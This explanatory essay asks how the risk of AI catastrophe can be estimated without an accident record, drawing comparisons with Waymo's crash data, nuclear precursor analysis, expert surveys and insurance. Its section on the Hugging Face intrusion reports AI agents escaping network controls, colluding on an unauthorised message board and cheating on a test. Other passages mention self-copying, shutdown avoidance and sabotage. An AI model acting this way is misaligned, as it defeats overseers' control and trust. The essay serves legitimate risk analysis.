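Developers put the cars into service without waiting for billions of test miles, and much of the record now comes from trips with passengers. Waymo, which began as Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while its cars had three. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

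Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but some of the work behind them has been peer-reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate was not significantly higher for any crash type.

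An independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, started with 1,692 crash records that companies had filed with the federal road safety regulator. The researchers excluded many duplicates, along with events such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car, which left 736 crashes. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

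Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

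The agreement is reassuring, but both comparisons use Waymo's own mileage figures. They also leave out motorways and cover cities with little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the fleet would only now be reaching Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold, after more than five years of public service.

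### Why counting works for cars

A driverless taxi has one restricted task, and miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure. A crash usually leaves damage or injuries that people notice, and human drivers provide a rate for comparison. The harm from one crash is limited, so a company can learn from dozens of crashes and stay in business. Nobody could estimate the rate of global catastrophes this way, because many of them would have to happen first.

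The count is much less useful if any of this is missing. Companies must report crashes to the American regulator but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers a full mileage figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. The method covers every company, but it cannot give a crash rate. A company whose cars have few intersection crashes might have good software, or its cars might have driven very little.

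Crash counts also miss failures that happen to do no damage. Waymo's taxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. They hit no one, so the trips count as safe miles in injury statistics, but a child stepping out from one of those buses could have been injured or killed. Waymo issued a software fix in November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator has since questioned whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it was in place.

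The regulator's query covers 2,895 vehicles that run on Waymo's software. A faulty update or a cyberattack could affect many of them at once, which is the common-cause problem again. Even the best AI record provides little evidence about how often that might happen, because it consists of separate, unrelated crashes over millions of miles.

### A billion users and no catastrophe

General-purpose models now have more than a billion weekly users and have not caused a catastrophe. If each user had even a one in a billion chance per week of causing a catastrophe, we would expect about one a week. We can therefore be confident that ordinary people using current products do not easily cause mass death with them.

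Forecasting the next year is much harder. ChatGPT, the first of these chatbots to become widely popular, appeared in November 2022. By the rule of three, about four years without a catastrophe supports an upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. That limit is so high that people would have accepted it without the data.

Counting users instead of years makes the total look more impressive but doesn't improve the forecast. If use doubles every year, there will be slightly more use in the coming year than in the previous four combined. The same clean record is then consistent with up to about three catastrophes in that year, because the tiny limit per user is multiplied by an enormous number of users.

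These limits also hold only if future models are like past ones. If all we knew was that 20 releases had caused no catastrophe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would still give the next release a one in 22 chance of causing one. Even that formula does not account for a new model with a dangerous skill that earlier ones lacked, such as designing a new pathogen.

Waymo's record has a milder form of this problem because the company pools miles driven by different software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so more than a third of its present total comes from the first half of 2026. Pooling is defensible because each version does the same task on similar streets, and the company checks each one before release.

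The dangerous conditions may also not have arisen yet. A model that would misuse control of a power grid can't do so while answering questions about recipes. The Fukushima plant ran for decades before a large enough tsunami hit it. An AI company might also give a model much more freedom inside the company than in public use, and then the record of public use doesn't show how the model behaves with that freedom. This happened in the most serious known AI incident of 2026.

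### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can carry out a long task by using software tools. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had been testing several models' cybersecurity skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

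Three outsiders investigated, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days on ways to cheat on the test.

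These agents were trying to get a better score, and there is no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone. The incident is therefore less alarming as evidence about the models' goals, but it shows that a harmless-looking aim was enough to make many agents cross several boundaries together.

CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings says the behaviour had appeared in the company's research systems by May, more than two months before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, including models breaking out of their test environments. The Davis-Besse accident was a similar warning before Three Mile Island.

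The outside investigation covered only part of that history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, beginning on 26 June, still weeks after the behaviour emerged. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of the earlier period, though the company deserves some credit for publishing an account that makes it look careless.

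OpenAI responded in a technical report in August, promising tighter network controls, regular automated security tests and a central team to handle incidents. It also said it would do more to monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work, and would change how it trains them. CyberScoop reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend, as much as a failure of security. If so, better network controls would address only part of the cause. These measures are too new to have a track record.

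Anthropic also disclosed unauthorised intrusions by its models in July 2026. Incidents at two leading companies are hard to blame on one badly run laboratory, but two companies are far too few to estimate how common such events are.

### Could anyone calculate how close these events came?

The nuclear precursor method counts a near miss as a fraction of an accident. To apply it to AI agents, analysts would have to agree on which accident to measure near misses against. A catastrophe is too remote from a hacked company for them to trace every step between the two. They could instead choose an intermediate event, such as a model continuing to run on outside computers where its developer cannot stop it. This would be the equivalent of core damage in a reactor, since it need not hurt anyone but would remove an important barrier.

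They would then need a count of comparable runs. Without one, a rise in incidents might mean that agents are becoming more dangerous or that companies are running more of them. It is also unclear how to count the July intrusion. Suppose a company ran a million agents that year in 100 large tests. The failure rate is one in about 830 runs if each of the 1,200 agents counts as a failure, but one in 100 tests if the whole intrusion counts as one event. Since the agents were communicating, treating them as 1,200 independent failures would be a mistake, like treating the three Fukushima meltdowns as unrelated.

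The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the event would have gone further. A reactor analyst knows which pumps were still available and roughly how often they fail. Someone analyzing an incident with AI agents needs to know whether the agents would have stopped on their own, whether staff would have noticed in time, and what else the agents could have reached. Suppose companies record five intrusions in a year. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes from those intrusions is 0.0005. If each had a one in 100 chance, it is 0.05. Nobody has evidence that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

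Investigators can obtain some of that evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether a particular part of its training caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

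AI developers can copy a model and run the same situation thousands of times, which reactor engineers cannot do with an accident like Three Mile Island in a real core. Developers could add a more harmful option to a simulated version of the situation and count how often the agents take it. If the agents refused in all of 3,000 independent runs, the true rate in that situation would probably be below one in 1,000. The test could replace a guess with data, although the result would apply only to that model and would be misleading if the agents recognised the simulation.

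OpenAI also says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is relevant to whether a customer's agents could do the same thing, but it should not lower the estimate for the July event, because those safeguards were not protecting the test. Bhopal's refrigeration unit was similarly idle and did not protect the city.

### What companies must report

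The nuclear precursor study depended on the reports that American plants had to file about failures and unusual events. The rules for AI mostly require reports only when the harm is more serious.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An incident without injuries can also count if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must therefore judge how dangerous such a near miss was before deciding whether to report it. Precursor analysis requires companies to report events first, so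 that analysts can then judge the danger.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these mainly as harm that has already occurred, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which brings the definition closer to covering near misses. Neither the Act nor the code requires companies to publish how many agents they run.

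A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports, as it did with driverless cars. Until June 2025 the American regulator required reports of any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues read each report, a method they call unsustainable as the fleets grow. Reactor analysts also had to discard most of their reports. For AI agents, sorting through trivial reports would probably still be worth the effort, since nobody yet knows which small failures lead to large ones.

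Public databases fill part of the gap, mostly with incidents that reached the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing one database's entries on driverless cars by miles driven in California. But the incidents were not limited to California, and some were near misses or software faults that no human driver would report. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, and neither trend was statistically significant. Researchers cannot calculate even a rough rate like this for general-purpose models, because they have no equivalent of mileage to divide by.

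### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a financial reason to find out how risky AI is, and for driverless cars they have enough data to start. In a study of claims over 25 million miles, Waymo cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* covers how to set premiums when such cars move into new conditions. Credibility weighting averages a client's record with that of a broader group and gives the client's record more weight as it grows. A new driverless taxi service can start near the rate for human drivers and earn a lower premium as it accumulates miles.

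General-purpose AI has no comparable group to start from. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In 2025, however, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover companies whose chatbots perform worse than expected. They could measure this failure by testing the chatbot's accuracy, and they used the tests to set the terms.

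One reason for caution is that many clients use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It should expect to pay $1 million a year on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $10 million in one year. If they all come from one faulty model, it will usually pay nothing, but once in 10,000 years it will owe $10 billion, which could bankrupt it.

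The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe. Most of the claims insurers have in mind are ordinary, such as a chatbot giving false information or a program discriminating against job applicants. Insurers in the 1950s also worried about losses they could not price, but they still offered reactors record amounts of cover.

### Why developers call the risk low

AI developers also publish their own risk assessments. In 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or safeguards. It argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. The company had no catastrophe rate to cite and relied mainly on tests, its knowledge of how it had trained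 the model, and observations of the model in use.

The argument about ability was probably the stronger of the two for that model, because testing whether a model can complete difficult tasks is easier than testing whether it has a hidden goal. But the argument becomes weaker as models improve. Once a model can coordinate a long intrusion, its developer has to rely much more on evidence about its goals and on outside safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies are uneven in publishing the documents that set out their models' intended uses and limitations, which also makes developers difficult to compare.

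Waymo also has to decide whether new software is safe before it carries passengers. It prepares a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and later uses crash data to check whether the argument was sound. AI developers have begun to write similar arguments and could check parts of them in the same way. A developer could state in advance how often it expects agents to evade their controls, then count the runs and publish how often they did. If OpenAI had published such a forecast, it would have had to explain a large miss after July, but outsiders would also have had a number for judging its next forecast.

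## Does the missing record explain AI experts' estimates, and does it justify them?

Developers who call the risk low are describing their current models, while researchers who give a probability of catastrophe are mostly thinking of future systems. The researchers' estimates are higher and vary far more.

The most cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. About half estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at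 10%*).

The other respondents answered one of two variants. One asked for the chance of the same outcome within 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The other asked for the chance that it would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, though no individual's were, because AI Impacts assigned each respondent one question at random.

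AI Impacts ran a successor survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across all three variants, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People favor round numbers when they estimate, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

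In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, was 0.38%. Individual estimates varied far more. Even without the seven people who answered zero, they ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. That is a factor of nearly 400,000, compared with 10,000 among the nuclear experts polled for the 1957 Brookhaven study.

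| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 10% |
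| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

Figures from individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates measure different things, so their average would not be meaningful.

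Some experts use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The study's examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome in this sense would be above 85%.

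### The reasons they give

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, comes close to giving the missing record as the reason for his estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that people have never created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he added, but he thought a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. The lack of precedent explains his hedging, but not why he settled on 10% rather than 1%.

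In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests that missing evidence may be why the debate about AI risk has become so polarised. He writes that developers do not understand how their own models work, and that this is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Researchers therefore cannot look inside a model and catch it planning to deceive them. They have only theoretical arguments that training might produce deceptive or power-seeking models, and some people find these arguments compelling while others find them laughable.

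This supports part of the proposed explanation, but Amodei points to the lack of an inspection method, which is different from the lack of an operating record. If researchers could reliably read a model's intentions, they could settle much of the argument before anyone had used the model. Without that ability, they could still be unsure about its intentions after it had run for ten years without an accident.

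Other experts give reasons that have little to do with an operating record. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, his reason is that researchers have no plan for aligning superintelligence (getting AI that is far more capable than people to follow human intentions) and are not clearly on track to find one. He also called the risk from current models low. More safe years with those models would therefore do little to change the estimate of someone with this view.

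David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, worries about how much people hand over to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI might improve itself but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier companies.

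No study has isolated the effect of the missing record on these estimates. The closest thing to an experiment is a survey of college graduates that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran alongside their 2022 tournament. They asked about existential risk from AI in different ways, and some respondents first saw the odds of various rare events. Those respondents gave much lower answers, and the results from different formats differed by a factor of nearly a million. Evidently, when people have no record to start from, the numbers they are shown can greatly change their estimates. But the respondents were members of the public, and the experiment changed the examples they saw, not the evidence about AI.

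Researchers could test this directly at little expense. They could ask one randomly chosen group of experts for their current estimates, and ask another what their estimates would be if highly capable agents had already run for 20 years without a serious loss of control. The difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much weight experts give to experience.

### Two camps compare notes

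In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from both sides to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

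The participants exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and the concerned group would be reassured if they did not. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the most useful questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

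The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years, by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive, or people to have more chances to correct mistakes, than the concerned group did, and they doubted that AI would kill or disempower nearly everyone this century.

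Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) describes a further disagreement about the burden of proof. Sceptics thought the claim that AI could end humanity was extraordinary and needed strong evidence. The concerned group thought the extraordinary step was building something more intelligent than people, and that whoever takes it should have to show that it is safe. While the evidence is weak, two people who start from these different positions can read the same evidence and still disagree widely.

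The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the dispute does not come from differences in access to information, since exposure to so much of it would otherwise have changed more minds. That reading is fair, but the participants could share only the information that existed, which did not include a record of highly capable AI in use. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that one side had missed something. It does not show whether decades of experience would bring the two sides together, as a growing record does when people agree on what to count. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

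It is also a small study, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so its medians can't be generalized to all experts. Smaller disagreements about individual steps can multiply into a gap of this size. Suppose that catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each a 26% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of 0.12%. Someone who gives each 72% gets about 19%. Neither estimate is absurd for any single step, and there are no failure data to correct either person.

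### How well the explanation holds up

Without an operating record, we should expect AI experts' estimates to vary widely, as they do. But the missing record doesn't by itself explain how high the estimates are, since early reactor experts also lacked a record and often gave tiny probabilities.

Surveys show no sign that AI experts became more reassured as use grew without a catastrophe. AI Impacts' 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, and by December 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using such systems. Reassurance should have lowered the estimates, but the median for the general question was 5% in 2022, 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The answers did not converge between 2022 and 2023 either, since half of them still fell within a band 19 percentage points wide. Only 149 people answered the question in 2022, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. Experts may have judged, reasonably,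 that chatbots writing emails are weak evidence about later systems.

Estimates can also agree without an operating record to support them. Kauk put the general survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is not evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Similarly, the handbooks agreed on a hose failure rate for 40 years largely because they repeated the same figure.

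Rapid progress could also explain the high figures, but the surveys that Portfolio describes suggest that it isn't the main influence. Researchers estimated when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That date moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and then to 2042. The median risk estimate stayed the same when the date moved by 12 years, and doubled when it moved by five. If faster progress were the main influence, the risk estimate should have changed more in 2023 than in the later survey.

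Expectations about AI progress may still explain why individual experts' estimates differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% likelihood, and another quarter gave 30%. Experts who disagree this much about AI's future abilities will also disagree about its dangers, whatever they think of its safety record.

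Arguments about misaligned goals explain the highest estimates better than the missing record does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the goals developers train into a system will not remain the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. They expect superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. The missing record hardly matters to someone who accepts that argument. It leaves the argument untested, because nobody can point to a superhuman system that has kept or lost its intended goals.

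Self-selection could also explain why the 59 summit participants gave a median of 25%, since people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks. It may have affected the tournament too, where specialists in nuclear war also gave a higher chance of human extinction from their subject than superforecasters did, by a factor of about seven. Because the gap appears in both subjects, it cannot come entirely from anything peculiar to AI.

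Selection is a weaker explanation for the estimates in the broad surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole group, so worried specialists did not produce that figure. Still, 85% of the people invited never replied, and indirect checks cannot fully establish what they think. Selection could also lower the estimates, since researchers who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it.

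The answer from people who had barely considered the matter weakens the case for treating 5% as expert knowledge. An estimate of 5% may simply be what a cautious person gives for something that seems unlikely but hard to rule out. If so, the missing record helps to explain the ordinary estimates of 5% or 10%, while the 50% and 90% estimates come from particular arguments.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

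Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can derive a probability from how often similar events have happened or from a tested theory. Astronomers can use both methods for asteroid impacts, by counting past impacts and calculating orbits. For AI there is no suitable reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to count) and no tested theory. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to treat one person's judgement as a measurement.

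A good record on other questions does not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in 10,000. There is a 99% chance that none of them happens. The forecaster's estimates are 100 times too high, but the absence of disasters is only weak evidence of the error, because there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if the estimates were correct.

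Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the difficulty is more basic, because an analyst cannot assign a probability to a harm that nobody has thought of. They propose that one team keep inventing detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and costly each would be. They model this on American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

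The Atlanta exercise shows that specialists can make useful estimates about an event that has never happened, provided someone has described it precisely. But the exercise specifies the bomb and covers only the losses. Underwriters assessing an AI scenario would also have to estimate how often to expect it, and they have no more data on that than anyone else.

However, every policy depends on a guess about the future, even if policymakers never write down a probability, as AI Impacts argues in defence of its surveys. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were lower. The two camps in the 2024 study gave estimates on either side of 0.2%. Even if nobody can estimate the risk,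 that does not justify calling it negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better incident reporting and stronger computer security would qualify. This is sound advice for inexpensive measures with other benefits, but it does not help governments decide whether to impose a long pause in AI development, which might be worth the great expense if the risk is 20% but not if it is tiny.

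### Must developers show safety first?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it, as the makers of medicines and nuclear reactors must. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it is unacceptable to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control. On this view, the missing record counts against developers. The public does not need to prove that the risk is 10%, because a company should not be allowed to impose a risk that it cannot show is small.

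This position has the considerable advantage of not relying on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which are very poor. However, it requires a standard of proof, and a strict one may be impossible to meet. The builders of the first power reactors and the operators of the first driverless taxis could not have met such a standard through testing alone. If the requirement amounts to a ban, its supporters also have to consider what people would lose, such as medical discoveries that would be delayed or never made.

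Supporters can answer that experience is only one kind of proof. The Manhattan Project's physicists relied on calculation, and the maker of a letter-sorting program can rely on the limits its surrounding software imposes. The requirement would therefore be hardest to meet for systems with wide abilities and a lot of freedom, as Russell and Bengio intend. Regulators could also ask for proof of something narrower than overall safety, such as that a system cannot copy itself onto outside computers.

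That answer is convincing for a system with enough access to do great harm. It is less convincing as a general rule for AI, because developers would have to prove the safety of many products that could do no more harm than ordinary software. The answer also leaves open who would judge the proof. Reactor manufacturers and regulators disagreed about emergency shutdown for 15 years.

### Does a clean history support a low figure?

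Sceptical forecasters reason that people have feared many technologies and none has wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't either. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one side of the tournament's dispute as stressing what is special about AI and the other as stressing how rarely technology causes catastrophes.

History alone does not bring the estimate down to the sceptics' 0.12%. If 100 powerful technologies have caused no extinctions, and that is all we know, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of causing extinction, or about 1%. Reaching 0.12% would take more than 800 such technologies. A sceptic can fairly say that the formula starts from too pessimistic an assumption, since bicycles and refrigerators were never going to end the world. But technologies that could never have caused extinction are not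 evidence about AI, and excluding them leaves a short list.

A more serious problem with the clean record is that nobody could have observed a different one. If humanity had developed 20 technologies that each had a 10% chance of causing extinction, it would have had a 12% chance of surviving them all, and any survivors would find no extinctions in the record. Carpenter and colleagues warn of a related mistake, inferring future risks only from past experience.

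Sceptics can reasonably reply that smaller disasters leave survivors to count them, so if technologies often came close to ending humanity, history should contain accidents that killed a tenth of it. Even the gas release at Bhopal killed only about one in a million of the people then alive. This is evidence that technological accidents usually stay far below the scale of extinction. Its relevance to AI depends on whether AI accidents will be like earlier ones. Escaped gas thins out as it spreads, whereas Hinton worries about AI that could look for ways round people's attempts to stop it.

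The sceptics' record on AI is mixed. You On AI Field Guide reports that a 2025 follow-up to the tournament found that both sides had badly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This doesn't show that their extinction estimates were wrong, but a forecaster whose low estimate relied on slow progress now has a reason to raise it. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the Forecasting Research Institute now regularly puts such questions to experts and forecasters and measures their accuracy over time. This will build a record of the forecasters' accuracy even while there is no record of the catastrophe itself.

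### When the argument may be wrong

Anyone who gives a very low probability of disaster is also claiming that the reasoning behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this claim in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety case for a particle collider as their main example. They divide the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

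Suppose a careful calculation puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in a million from the case where the calculation is sound, plus one in 1,000 times one in 100, or ten in a million, from the case where it is flawed. The total is about 11 in a million, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

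Once the calculated risk is low enough, checking the argument for flaws reduces the total risk more than adding safeguards does. If the engineers add safeguards that cut the calculated risk to one in a billion, the total falls only from 11 in a million to ten. If independent reviewers instead reduce the chance of a flaw in the argument to one in 10,000, the total falls to two in a million.

Ord and colleagues give real cases of flawed arguments, including the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. They had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would play almost no part in the reaction, but it played a significant part. These were experts using a well-tested theory, so giving an argument a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw doesn't imply that the people who made it are incompetent.

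The Kudankulam operator's figure is one core damage accident in ten million reactor-years. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the reactors would in that case be only as safe as the world's have been, with one accident in about 3,300 reactor-years, the estimate rises to one in 320,000. That is about 30 times the operator's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of error. The adjustment is rough, but the operating record provides a sensible accident rate to use if the analysis is wrong.

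AI experts can do the same calculation, but they have to invent a figure for the risk if their reasoning is flawed. A sceptic might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and admit a 10% chance that the reasoning behind that estimate is flawed. If the risk given flawed reasoning is 1%, the total is about 0.2%. If it is 10%, the total is 1.1%, about nine times the original estimate.

The same allowance lowers high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, and who gives that argument an even chance of being sound, should estimate about 50% if the risk would otherwise be 10%, and about 45% if it would otherwise be 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how far the person trusts the argument, and little on what the risk would be if the argument were unsound. For the sceptic, that second figure makes a fivefold difference, and there is no record to show which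 value is right.
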